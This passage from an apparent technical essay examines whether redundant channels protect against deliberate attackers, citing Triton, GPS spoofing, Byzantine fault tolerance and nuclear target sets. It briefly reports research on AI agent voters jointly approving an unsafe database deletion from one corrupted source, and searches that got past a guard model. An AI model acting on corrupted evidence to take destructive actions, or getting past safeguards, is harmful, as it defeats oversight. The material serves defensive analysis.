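In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2017), Mandiant had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant by accident. If they meant to stop it, the safe shutdown did what they wanted. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, a joint advisory with the FBI and the Department of Energy, says that the refinery closed for several days. MITRE, which keeps a catalogue of attack techniques, says it closed for more than a week. Dragos considers a shutdown the most likely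 and easiest outcome of an attack on safety controllers, so failing safe doesn't fully protect an operator who counts lost production as a harm.

Schneider Electric addressed the vulnerability in a controller version released in June 2018, and later models check digital certificates before accepting a program. The three processors still take their program from one place, and CISA warns that an intruder on the programming workstation could use the certificates stored there.

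One incident is enough to refute the claim that three voting processors stop an attacker, but we can't use it to estimate a beta factor, an attack rate, or how often the processors' comparison would catch the next attempt. Two attempts at one plant ended in a shutdown, but both involved early versions of the same faulty software.

### False positions in airliners

An airliner typically carries at least two satellite-navigation receivers, so the crew still have a position if one breaks. Spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals, defeats them all without anyone touching the aircraft. The antennas sit close together on one fuselage and pick up the same broadcast, and the civil GPS signal they have traditionally used carries no proof of its origin. Each receiver works correctly and calculates the same false position. The receivers therefore agree, which crews would normally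 take as confirmation.

Crews began reporting many such cases over Iraq in September 2023. OPSGROUP, a network of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the airline association IATA reported that GPS signal losses on aircraft had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. That figure is a poor measure of spoofing because it also includes jamming. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the crew can at least see that something is wrong.

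An inertial reference system calculates position from the aircraft's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, which makes it a useful backup to GPS. But its estimate drifts by up to a mile or two an hour, so many aircraft correct it with GPS. A false correction then spoils the combined position, and two channels based on different physics fail together. Voting wouldn't necessarily help, because two spoofed receivers would outvote one untouched inertial system.

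The error can also reach the terrain-warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. A false position can trigger an order to pull up at cruising altitude or suppress a warning the crew need. After several false alarms, pilots may distrust a real one. Simpler warnings based on the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, don't need the aircraft's position and so remain available.

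The sources that helped crews were those that GPS had never corrected: ground radio beacons, the inertial position where the aircraft kept an uncorrected copy, and air traffic controllers with radar. In one of the 2023 cases, a business jet lost its navigation north of Baghdad and followed controllers' headings to Doha. EASA and IATA have therefore called for a minimum network of traditional ground beacons as a backup to satellites.

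Unlike attacks such as Triton, spoofing has happened often enough to estimate a rate. Much of it is probably a side effect of military efforts to confuse drones and missiles, so for an airline it is much like bad weather on a known route. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's view that frequent, undirected attacks can have usable statistics. But a count of affected flights doesn't show what someone could do by targeting one airliner at the worst point of its approach. It also doesn't measure how reliable the receivers are, since they were working as designed.

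### Which attacks become public

Triton was discovered because it went wrong. If the altered program had loaded without error, the plant might have kept running with compromised controllers, and the attack would not have appeared in any record until someone used those controllers.

Successful defences are also hard to see. The Department of Justice alleges that the same group researched similar refineries in the United States, and that between February and July 2018 it tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. The attempt became public four years later, through a criminal case. Security companies also deliberately withhold information. Dragos states that it is never the first to reveal a new industrial threat publicly. It told its customers and the US government about Triton, and published only after the information had come out elsewhere. This gives operators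 time to protect themselves, but it means outsiders see only a selection of cases.

A made-up example shows how much the selection can matter. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on redundant systems and 20 succeed. If half of the successes but only one in 50 of the failures become public, the public record contains ten successes and about 20 failures. An analyst would conclude that a third of attacks succeed, when the true figure is 2%.

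If successful attackers stay hidden, the public record instead understates their success rate. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, but only two of those intruders are discovered because the rest lie dormant. If one in 50 of the 800 failures becomes public, the record contains two successes and 16 failures, a success rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. An analyst can't tell which correction to make without knowing how often each kind of case is reported.

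## Which kinds of redundancy still hold against an attacker?

The public record of attacks is too selective to show which redundant designs resist them, so engineers have to examine what each design assumes. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can judge redundancy in general, because the value of a second channel depends on the attack and on how the channels differ. They are answering the usual objection that an attacker who can defeat one copy of a defence can defeat two.

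### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Designers who use separation keep channels away from shared causes of failure, for example with different rooms, power supplies or programming teams. At best, this makes the channels' failures independent. With forced diversity, designers also make the channels respond differently to causes they can't avoid sharing, for instance by requiring each team to use a different algorithm. With tailored diversity, they use knowledge of each channel's weaknesses to choose a partner that is strong where the channel is weak. They might pair two devices that are most reliable at different temperatures. Both forced and tailored diversity can in theory reduce joint failures to zero.

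Independent channels always share some demand on which both can fail, so an informed attacker can look for that demand even if the channels are perfectly separated. A designer who expects attacks needs one of the other two kinds of redundancy.

Two intrusion detectors that cover each other's weaknesses can miss fewer attacks together than two that each perform better alone. In a hypothetical example, detector A misses 1% of password attacks and 60% of attacks that use malformed messages, while detector B misses 60% of password attacks and 1% of malformed-message attacks. Detectors C and D each miss 10% of both kinds. If the two kinds of attack are equally common, A and B each miss about 30% of attacks, so a buyer comparing detectors individually would choose C and D. But if misses are independent within each kind of attack, A and B together miss 0.6% of attacks, while C and D together miss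 1%.

The gap is wider without the independence assumption. A pair can't miss more of either kind of attack than its better detector for that kind does, so A and B together miss at most 1%, however the attacker mixes the two kinds, while the rivals could miss 10%.

This limit applies to the average attack of each kind. An attacker who finds the particular malformed message that B misses will get past B every time, and may well get past A. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend attack categories so narrow that at least one detector responds in nearly the same way to every attack in the category. They would also divide the categories by conditions such as heavy or light network traffic.

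### The 13 root servers

The 13 root name servers in Littlewood and Strigini's example can each do the others' job, which makes them a one-out-of-13 system. With accidents, password guessing and floods of traffic added to the earlier threats, the value of the same 13 servers ranges from excellent to negative:

| Threat | Effect of having 13 servers |
|---|---|
| Fire, flood or hardware fault at one site | Failures are close to independent, so losing all 13 is extremely unlikely |
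| Physical attack on the buildings | Close to 13 times the effort of one attack |
| Guessing a strong, separate password for each server | 13 times the effort |
| Flooding the servers with traffic from stolen computers | Little benefit, because attackers can cheaply steal more computers |
| A flaw in software that all the servers run | Almost no benefit |
| Corrupting one server so that it subverts the others | Harmful, because any of the 13 will do |

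In the last row, the servers depend on one another like links in a chain. If each had an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance of at least one being corrupted would be about 12%.

Placing servers far apart may even make physical attacks on them negatively correlated, because an enemy with few people who attacks a site in California is less likely to be attacking one in Virginia at the same moment. Distance does not protect against a software flaw the servers share. Protecting against one requires different software, which Littlewood and Strigini thought the servers probably had.

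### Variants that no single input can subvert

Tailored diversity is easiest to defend when the designer builds the difference in. Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *N-Variant Systems*, did this for internet servers. (This is Benjamin Cox, not the critic of terrorism risk formulas.) They run two or more versions of one program, called variants, which a tool generates automatically:

1. A component called the polygrapher copies each incoming request to every variant.
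2. The variants process the request. They behave identically on normal requests.
3. A monitor compares the variants whenever they ask the operating system to do something, such as send a reply.
4. If their behaviour differs, the monitor stops the request before any result leaves the machine, and restarts the variants in a clean state.

Many attacks trick a program into using a memory address supplied by the attacker. Cox and colleagues therefore give the two variants memory areas that don't overlap, so that every address valid in one variant is invalid in the other. Both variants receive the same address from the attacker, so at least one of them makes an illegal memory access, which the operating system detects. Another variation tags instructions to detect injected code.

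The security argument needs two properties. The variants must stay in equivalent states on normal requests, and any input of the chosen class that compromises one variant must push another into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm. If both hold, no input of that class compromises the system unnoticed, even if the attacker knows everything about the variants. The argument doesn't depend on the operational profile, so it holds no matter who chooses the inputs or how rare they are.

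In the Triton attack, the comparison between processors exposed the intruders only because their alterations didn't match. An N-variant design is meant to guarantee the mismatch. Its protection is still limited in several ways:

- It covers only the chosen class of attacks. An intruder with a stolen password sends a normal request, and both variants obey it. Each new class needs its own variation, such as the one for a class of data-corruption attacks that Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues describe in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*.
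- The proof applies to an ideal system. Cox and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully prove or continuously check the equivalence of real variants, so they combine a partial argument with limited checks.
- An attacker who controls the monitor controls the comparison.
- Detection interrupts the service. Cox and colleagues count it as a success when an attack that could have stolen or altered data only causes a shutdown. That suits a plant with a safe shutdown but not an aircraft's flight controls.

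In *Tolerance of Design Faults*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues apply a looser version of the idea to a laptop that would connect to an airliner during maintenance. A hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems on one computer, runs the same maintenance program on two of them. It passes the technician's input to both and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, both stop, and the technician reboots, changes laptop or goes back to the older equipment.

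Powell and colleagues argue that malware infecting both systems would alter the two outputs differently. Their attack experiments on a prototype, such as changing values on the screen, supported this. This is reasonable to expect of ordinary malware that the laptop picked up on the internet. But an attacker who targets this laptop can try to make both systems give the same false output, and the design does not make that impossible, as separate memory areas do for a shared address. A fault in the maintenance program itself would also appear in both copies. The design fails if an attacker compromises the hypervisor, which Powell and colleagues consider much harder because it is simpler than an operating system and runs only during maintenance.

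### Outvoting compromised channels

Another approach is to assume that some channels will be compromised and limit what they can do. In a two-out-of-three system, one compromised channel is always outvoted as long as nobody tampers with the voter. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), in *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, put the voter in a protected layer that they assume attackers can't reach.

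Byzantine fault tolerance removes the need for a trusted central voter. It keeps a group of computers, called replicas, working correctly even if an attacker controls some of them and coordinates their messages. Let n be the number of replicas and f the largest number that the attacker may control. The required size follows in three steps:

1. Compromised replicas may never answer, so the group has to be able to act on the agreement of n − f replicas.
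2. Any two sets of n − f replicas have at least n − 2f members in common.
3. To prevent two contradictory decisions, at least one common member must be honest, so n − 2f must be greater than f. The smallest such n is 3f + 1.

Tolerating one compromised replica (f = 1) takes four replicas, three of which must agree. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, so at least one shared replica is honest and won't support contradictory decisions. A user accepts an answer once f + 1 replicas, here two, report the same one. Castro and Liskov built such a system, described in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000). They assume that the attacker can delay messages, but not forever, and can't break the cryptography that identifies each sender.

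Replication protects a service from interruption and false answers but makes secrets easier to steal, because each copy is one more place to steal them from. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three servers should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives the servers its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the 7, but a line through a single point could have any height at x = 0. (Real schemes use a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret.) No amount of computing will let an attacker with one share work out the secret, and the owner can still recover it after losing one server.

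### What justifies the limit on compromised channels?

The proofs guarantee correct behaviour if the attacker controls at most f replicas. They don't show that the attacker will be limited to f, which is doubtful if the replicas are identical.

Suppose that each replica has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given month. If compromises are independent, two or more of four replicas are compromised in the same month about once in 1,700 months, and three or more of seven about once in 29,000. If one flaw lets an attacker compromise every replica, both systems exceed f, the number of compromised replicas they can tolerate, once in 100 months. Choosing f from the first two figures therefore assumes independence.

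Running different software on each replica addresses shared flaws, but Di Giandomenico and colleagues note that an attacker may also affect several replicas at once by cutting off a site that houses them or deceiving an administrator whose security rules cover them all. The replicas therefore need separate sites and administrators as well.

The benefit of using different software is hard to quantify. Di Giandomenico and colleagues say that each setting needs a dedicated study, and cite Garcia and colleagues' work on operating systems (2014 and 2020) as an example. Running a different operating system on each replica doesn't eliminate shared vulnerabilities, and that work includes designs for coping with them.

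Counts of shared vulnerabilities can also mislead. If two operating systems each had 500 published flaws and shared two of them, the 0.4% overlap would be a kind of beta factor. Like other beta factors, it would be a poor guide to the risk from an informed attacker, who needs only one shared flaw, possibly an unpublished one.

Replicas can also fail together because they read the same false information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) consider AI agents that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. If a monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, every agent that relies on it may approve the deletion. He and Yu therefore count the fewest sources that would have to go wrong to affect enough voters to carry the decision. Under a three-out-of-five rule, that number is one if three agents read the same source, and adding voters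 without raising the threshold can't increase it.

They simulated groups of three voters after a fault had corrupted one source:

| Voters | Unsafe approvals, two votes needed | Unsafe approvals, three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

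The simulation used no language models. Its simulated voters repeated the false information with probabilities that He and Yu had set, so the table shows what follows from their assumptions. They have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models. The simulation also left out flaws in the models themselves. If an attacker knew a phrasing that misleads one model, three copies of that model would offer little protection, even if each copy had separate evidence, so the table is not an argument against using different models.

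A companion paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), adds a term to the Byzantine limit. Besides the f voters that an attacker controls, up to e others may follow every rule of the protocol and still approve the same bad proposal. A bad proposal can then collect f + e votes, so the threshold must exceed this total. He and Yu suggest estimating e from calibration data. If the data come from ordinary proposals, the estimate has the same defect as a beta factor estimated from accidents.

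### A simple channel with a proven range

In a Simplex design, a complex channel is normally in control, and a simple channel that engineers can verify monitors it and takes over when necessary. Let D be the set of demands on which the engineers have proved that the simple channel works. The pair can't fail on any demand in D, whatever the complex channel does, because the pair fails only when both channels fail. This holds without assuming that the channels fail independently, and even if an attacker knows every demand on which the complex channel fails.

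*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier design of this kind for automated cars. A neural network drives, and a conventional program checks the LiDAR data for obstacles. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. This minimum height increases with distance.

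With made-up values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, a 75 cm cone is certain to be detected from 27.5 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 51 km/h, so the proof guarantees a safe stop only up to that speed. If an attacker leaves a 40 cm object instead, detection is guaranteed only from 10 metres and the safe speed falls to about 28 km/h. Engineers have to set the speed limit for the lowest object that could do serious harm, not for the objects that usually lie on roads.

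The guarantee depends on height and distance, so reshaping a cone's surface, as Cao and colleagues did, shouldn't defeat the program as long as the conditions of the proof hold. But the proof assumes that the LiDAR data correspond to the road. An attacker who removes points with a laser violates that assumption, so the proof no longer applies. An attacker can also add false points that the program treats as an obstacle the network has missed, and in the earlier design its only response was a full stop.

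Bansal and colleagues want to make such interventions less drastic. Their program first reports to the driving network which limit it has broken and lets it choose another action, and takes over only if the new action is also unsafe. The program also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are, which safety standards normally forbid because nobody can verify that estimate. They allow it because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. This separation keeps a fault in one from spreading to the other, but it protects less against an attacker, because both functions use the same sensor data and one altered scene might mislead both.

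### Restoring channels faster than attackers take them

The assumption that at most f replicas are compromised becomes harder to justify the longer the system runs, because an attacker can take one replica this year and another next year. Castro and Liskov therefore restore every replica periodically, even those no one suspects, since a compromised replica may behave normally until the attacker controls enough of them. The assumption then has to hold only within a short window. In their tests, windows of two to ten minutes slowed the service very little.

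Suppose an attacker works on four replicas at the same time but separately, and takes an average of ten days to compromise each one. Without restoration, two are compromised after about six days on average. If the owner restores all of them every ten minutes, two are compromised within the same ten-minute window about once in seven years.

Frequent restoration helps against attacks that arrive separately, which agrees with Popov's results on cleansing, but an attacker can defeat it by preparing first. Someone who has used a test machine to find a flaw common to all four replicas can exploit it on all of them within seconds, and again after each restoration. Di Giandomenico and colleagues therefore recommend changing each variant as much as possible at each restoration. They also add spare variants, because a variant can't vote while it is being restored.

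The attacker must not be able to interfere with restoration. Castro and Liskov use a hardware timer that regularly interrupts each replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory. A separate chip holds the replica's private key and never reveals it. The replicas also replace the keys for their messages about once a minute, so that an intruder can't keep impersonating a replica after it recovers. An attacker who floods the network can lengthen the window of vulnerability, but the replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator if one takes too long. This design assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machines.

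A compromised web server can alter the database or files that its clean replacement will read, and so compromise the replacement too. Polinsky, Martin and colleagues raise this problem in *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) and use diverse variants to stop malicious changes from reaching storage. Administrators can choose how long the protection should hold, from seconds to days or more, but longer protection requires more computing.

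### Random choices and secrets

Owners can also try to make the channels unpredictable. In one scheme that Di Giandomenico and colleagues propose, more variants run than the voter needs, and the voter randomly picks which results to count. The variants get no feedback on whether their results counted, so an attacker can't tell whether the effort spent on a particular variant was wasted.

Random selection doesn't always beat using every variant. Compare a majority vote of five variants with a majority vote of three that the voter picks at random from the same five:

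| Variants the attacker controls | All five vote | Random three vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| 2 | never succeeds | succeeds 30% of the time |
| 3 | always succeeds | succeeds 70% of the time |
| 4 | always succeeds | always succeeds |

The random draw helps the defender when the attacker holds three variants but hurts when the attacker holds two. With two variants and ten attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so the draw is useful only where failed attempts set the attacker back or lead to an investigation. Di Giandomenico and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the voter counts the most recently restored variants. The attacker may know which ones these are, but has had the least time to compromise them. They consider decoys, which imitate working variants without doing anything, less useful because an attacker who can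 study a power grid for years will learn to recognise them.

Carlini and colleagues require that nobody can extract a secret and that its owner can easily replace it, but both requirements are hard to meet in practice. Cox and colleagues note that attackers have broken several defences that hide the layout of a program's memory, and that secrets also leak through insiders and the side effects of running a program.

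Suppose a program's memory has 65,536 possible layouts and an attacker can test 100 a second. The attacker finds a fixed layout in about five and a half minutes on average. If the owner changes the layout after every wrong guess, the average rises only to 11 minutes. Each wrong guess typically crashes the program, so the owner can instead stop the service after ten of them. This reduces the attacker's chance of success to about one in 6,600, but it also lets anyone shut the service down with ten bad requests.

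Castro and Liskov's message keys come close to meeting both requirements, unlike a channel's failure region. The keys are 128 bits long, which makes guessing them infeasible, and they expire within about a minute.

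## What must a redundancy argument show when an attacker is in scope?

Some redundant designs come with a description of the attacker they should withstand. An N-variant server resists one class of memory attack, and a Byzantine fault-tolerant group of computers tolerates a stated number of compromised replicas. The usual argument for pairing a camera with a LiDAR has no such description, because multiplying two failure probabilities doesn't require one. Engineers can add one, but they then have to change how they credit the second channel.

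### The steps

1. State the threat model: what the attacker knows, can do and can spend.
2. For each thing the attacker can do, list the channels it can defeat, and treat those channels as failed.
3. Show that the remaining channels keep the system safe.
4. Give credit for a channel within the attacker's reach only with support. Acceptable support is a proof that no reachable demand defeats all the channels, evidence that each channel takes a separate capability to defeat, or attacks on the assembled system with a stated budget.
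5. Calculate the probability of accidental joint failure as a separate claim, for ordinary demands only.
6. Name the events that would force a revision.

Suppose a plant has two electronic shutdown channels and a mechanical relief valve, any one of which can relieve dangerous pressure. Someone who has broken into the plant's network can defeat both electronic channels but not the valve, while someone with a wrench and access to the pipe can disable only the valve. The redundancy argument holds against either attacker but fails against a person with both capabilities, so the engineer has to say whether the threat model includes such a person.

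"Failed" in step 2 has to mean "does whatever helps the attacker most", since a hijacked channel can send false signals as well as go silent. If a false alarm is dangerous, as when it triggers hard braking in traffic, engineers need a second argument for that hazard, and the same pair of channels may satisfy only one of the two arguments.

### Target sets in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have used much of this form since the late 1970s. A target set is a combination of equipment, or of places in the plant, that intruders would have to reach to cause a radioactive release. *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008) describes how to find these sets. The analyst starts with the fault trees in the plant's risk study, which show the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. They keep the logic,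 ignore the probabilities, and replace each failure with the area where an intruder could cause it.

A made-up plant has two cooling pumps, in rooms 1 and 2, and needs only one of them. Both run on electricity from the grid or from a diesel generator in room 3. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, as does the generator, and the grid is down on one demand in 10,000. If all these failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands, and the plant loses all power once in ten million. A risk study would therefore rank the loss of power as the smaller problem.

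The generator in room 3 is the easier target for an intruder. Varnado and Whitehead tell the analyst to assume that outside power is lost during the attack, so wrecking the generator is enough. The target sets are room 3 alone, and rooms 1 and 2 together. To block both, the owner has to protect room 3 and one of the pump rooms. The pump in the unprotected room gets no credit against intruders, although it still counts in the accident calculation.

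The analyst also edits the list of events. Acts beyond the "design basis threat", the regulator's official threat model, come out. Acts that the risk study dropped because they almost never happen by chance go in, such as a massive breach of a component with no moving parts, which somebody with explosives may be able to cause. Several other assumptions follow the same logic:

- All equipment outside the plant's protected area counts as lost, unless it would do more harm by continuing to run.
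- Intruders may not know which trays carry the important cables, but the plant earns no credit for their ignorance.
- The plant can take credit for an operator's action only if, among other conditions, there is enough time for it, people can get to the place, and the attackers can't interfere.

The analyst needn't assume that vital equipment fails randomly during the attack. This is reasonable for a single assault, because a pump that fails once in 1,000 demands probably won't fail on that one. It would be unreasonable for an object on a road, where a new car arrives every few seconds and each one is another chance for a random failure to coincide with the attack. An attacker could also wait until a pump is out for repair. Varnado and Whitehead handle this case separately, for example by having the owner protect an alternate area with redundant equipment during the repair.

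The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* requires operators to document how they identify target sets, to consider cyberattacks, and to check whether equipment changes affect the protective strategy. In March 2026 the regulator added an optional set of rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for physical protection of licensed activities at commercial nuclear plants* (2026), for plants licensed under its new framework for advanced reactors. Under these rules, an operator identifying target sets must not assume that the security force will succeed. A plant is exempt from the rest of the section if its operator shows, without relying on guards or operator actions, that no target set is within the official attacker's capabilities. This exemption gives operators a reason to choose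 designs for which step 3 succeeds on engineering alone.

Outsiders can check the form of these arguments but not the results. The regulator's guide to the process, revised in 2019, is marked restricted, and the industry's template for documenting target sets is non-public, according to an NRC letter. The details may also change, because NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace prescriptive security rules with performance-based and risk-informed ones.

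### Evidence that earns credit for a reachable channel

Treating every reachable channel as failed is a severe assumption that would leave many systems with no redundancy credit. The three kinds of support in step 4 let engineers recover some of that credit, though some justify more than others.

A proof justifies the most credit, but it has to cover the whole reachable set and name the version of each channel to which it applies. It will also rest on assumptions, such as that LiDAR data correspond to the road. Engineers should take each assumption back to step 2 and check whether any of the attacker's capabilities can break it. If one can, the proven channel counts as failed against that capability.

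Evidence that defeating each channel takes a separate capability supports a weaker claim, because it rules out attackers who have only one capability but not those who have both. A physical explanation, such as LiDAR measuring distance and not colour, is a good reason to expect separation, but testers still have to check it by using the first capability on the second channel. They need many trials, since even 300 detections without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of about one in 100. They should also choose the paint that causes the LiDAR the most trouble, since an attacker could do the same.

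Attacks on the assembled system are often the only evidence available for neural networks. One successful attack refutes the claim for that capability, but a failed one shows only that these methods found nothing within this budget. The test report should therefore give the search methods, what the testers knew, how many candidates they tried and how often they repeated the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength is a property of the safeguard stack, adversary and protected model together. Their short search got past the guard model far more often than their long one, so several different searches may be more informative than one long one. They also disclose that they could not adapt their attack to one of the defences within their budget, which is the kind of detail readers need.

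### Security-informed safety cases

Engineers in several industries, including rail, offshore oil and nuclear power, must present a safety case, a structured argument that a system meets its safety requirements. They divide its claims into smaller ones and support each of the smallest with evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, work out how such a case must change when attackers are in scope, using an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. They write out the existing case, review how security affects each claim, look for security controls that could support the claims, and repeat the review because the controls change the design.

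The outline by Bloomfield and colleagues begins with the claim that the device delivers its service safely. They want the environment, which safety cases often leave implicit, to include explicit threat models that describe the attackers and their resources. They also expect security to challenge the independence of safety barriers, but they don't give a rule for how much credit a barrier then deserves. The six steps provide one such rule.

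Some of the changes affect claims that a redundancy argument usually takes for granted:

- The purchased device must match the one that the evaluators tested. Small digital changes already make this hard to show, and it matters more if someone may tamper with the device on the way.
- The evidence must be trustworthy. A software tool could insert malicious code, or someone could arrange for it to leave out its findings.
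- The device must not leak information that would make a successful attack much more likely.
- The device must stay safe in future, although attackers improve and its protections weaken. This may shorten the time for which equipment can stay in service.

The last of these is why the argument includes step 6. Maintenance records give some warning that a valve is worn, but a published attack can invalidate a security claim overnight without any change to the equipment.

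Bloomfield and colleagues present an outline and expect difficulties in applying it. For example, they think it will be problematic to demonstrate that security risks meet the British legal test of being "as low as reasonably practicable". Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues later applied the approach to the safety demonstration of a smart device in *Security-Informed Safety*. British official advice now supports the general idea. *Security-informed safety*, from the government's protective security authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. But *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a British association of safety engineers (SCSC), still found little guidance on how to structure a joint argument, and offers its own framework.

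### The camera and the LiDAR, rewritten

The usual argument is that a camera and a LiDAR fail independently because they work on different physical principles, so if each misses an obstacle once in 1,000 demands, both miss it once in a million demands.

A version that allows for an attacker might read as follows, with invented test results:

1. When nobody interferes, and on the roads and in the weather for which the car is approved, both sensors miss the same obstacle at most once in 10,000 demands. In 200,000 test encounters they did so ten times.
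2. The attacker can buy the car and study its software. On the road, the attacker can put marks on the surface of things already there, aim laser signals at the LiDAR, and leave an object of any shape. The attacker can't alter the car itself, for which there is a separate argument.
3. Marks can defeat the camera, which therefore counts as failed. The LiDAR still detects the obstacle, and the car brakes on the LiDAR's report alone. In tests with 10,000 marked objects the LiDAR missed ten, which supports a limit of one in 500.
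4. Laser signals can defeat the LiDAR, which therefore counts as failed. The camera still detects the obstacle, and the car brakes on the camera's report alone. Tests have shown that the same lasers don't blind the camera.
5. An attacker who uses marks and lasers together can defeat both sensors. The pair earns no credit beyond the extra cost and the need to synchronise the two methods.
6. A shaped object can defeat both sensors by itself. Redundancy earns no credit, and the car relies on a separately verified obstacle check and a speed limit that goes with it.
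7. The developer will revise the argument after any update to either sensor's software, any joint miss that nobody can explain, any approval for new roads or weather, and any published attack that lets one capability affect both sensors.

The first claim replaces one in a million with one in 10,000, which the joint tests support. If the sensors were independent, the expected number of joint misses in 200,000 encounters would be 0.2, so there would probably have been none. The ten joint misses imply a beta of about 5%, which the developer would have learned without considering attackers.

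Claims 3 and 4 both credit the second sensor with turning a certain failure into a rare one, but this credit is much smaller than the original argument suggested. If the LiDAR's misses are random and 5,000 cars pass a marked obstacle before someone removes it, the limit of one in 500 allows up to ten cars to fail to detect it. If the misses are repeatable, nearly all marked objects will fool no cars, and an occasional one will fool every car that passes.

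The wording "things already there" in claim 2 therefore matters. An attacker who can test ordinary objects on a replica could find one that the LiDAR already misses, then mark it so that the camera misses it too. The attacker defeats both sensors by choosing the right object, although neither capability does so alone. Such an attacker belongs under claim 6, even though the object has an ordinary shape. The attacker in claim 4 can similarly wait for low sun or heavy rain, so the developer should support that claim with the camera's miss rate in the worst conditions in which the car may drive.

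The physical separation also needs checking on both sides. Cao and colleagues note that lasers can affect a camera's input, and marks may affect LiDAR too. Some LiDAR software uses the strength of the returned light, which depends on the surface, as well as its timing. A coating that absorbs infrared light might therefore affect LiDAR even though ordinary paint doesn't. If tests confirmed this, marks would move from claim 3 to claim 6.

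Both claims also depend on the rest of the car. They assume that the fusion software brakes on either sensor's report, and the developer can take no credit for them if it brakes only when the sensors agree. If it does brake on either report, the developer also needs the separate argument about false alarms. Guidance from the University of York gives an example of a vehicle that crashes into obstacles its LiDAR has detected correctly, because someone has sent false data to the planner that sets its speed.

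Claim 6 is the hardest to meet in a practical car. In the earlier example of an obstacle check with a proven range, the car could be sure of stopping for a 40 cm object only below about 28 km/h. Few people would buy a car limited to that speed on main roads. Ordinary automatic emergency braking, which often uses radar or ultrasonic sensors, is a weaker substitute. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time, and add that a car that does stop suddenly may be hit from behind.

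A developer who rejects the speed limit has to state that the car has no proven defence against a shaped object above 28 km/h. The developer can still limit the damage, for instance by warning the rest of the fleet after one car hits an object it failed to detect, though this would not protect the first car. A regulator might accept this risk, but nobody would have known about it from the original one-in-a-million figure.

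### Objections

An attacker with unlimited means defeats every argument of this kind, since step 3 fails whenever the list in step 2 includes all the channels. Whether an argument succeeds therefore depends heavily on the threat model, and a carmaker that writes its own has an incentive to leave out attackers its car can't withstand. In the nuclear case the regulator sets the threat, which removes that incentive, but Wyss lists the design basis threat among the traditional tools with many problems. A pass/fail test against it doesn't distinguish a plant that barely withstands the specified attacker from one that would withstand a much stronger one.

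Besides a pass or fail, engineers can use this form to report the easiest combination of capabilities that leaves too few channels working, such as a laser and some paint, or one shaped object. Wyss suggests that managers then ask whether the easiest attacks are difficult enough to deter the adversaries they are concerned about. Bloomfield and colleagues treat resilience to attackers beyond the threat model as a separate and harder problem. There, the useful question is how much harm follows when the channels have failed.

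Critics can also fairly object to the third kind of evidence in step 4, because failing to find an attack doesn't show that none exists. The target-set method avoids this problem by counting equipment as defeated once intruders reach it, even if nobody has worked out how they would defeat it. For neural networks, that rule would often leave no channel to credit, even though Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model stopped nearly everything that one long search produced. A reasonable compromise is to accept this kind of evidence where the owner would notice a successful attack and could replace the channel before much harm was done. That may be true of a safeguard on an online service, but it is much less likely for a shutdown system that goes years between demands.

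Proofs have a related weakness, because they cover only the inputs and events that somebody thought to model. Varnado and Whitehead warn that a basic reactor risk study considers only damage to the core, so an analyst who copied its list would miss the spent fuel pool. They describe four ways to list the acts that could start an accident and recommend using all four to make the list as complete as possible, but none of them shows that it is complete. With this form of argument, once someone finds an omission, the engineer can add it to step 2 as a new capability and see at once which channels it removes.

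The last objection is that counting a reachable channel as failed discards useful numbers about the protection it still provides. In the power-grid simulation, a second channel roughly halved the losses even when the attacker compromised both, and a designer who counted that channel as worthless might leave it out. Such simulations remain useful for choosing between designs, as long as nobody treats their output as a failure rate under attack. Even Wyss, who rejects attack probabilities for long-term decisions, allows that broad comparisons between safety and security risks may be useful.

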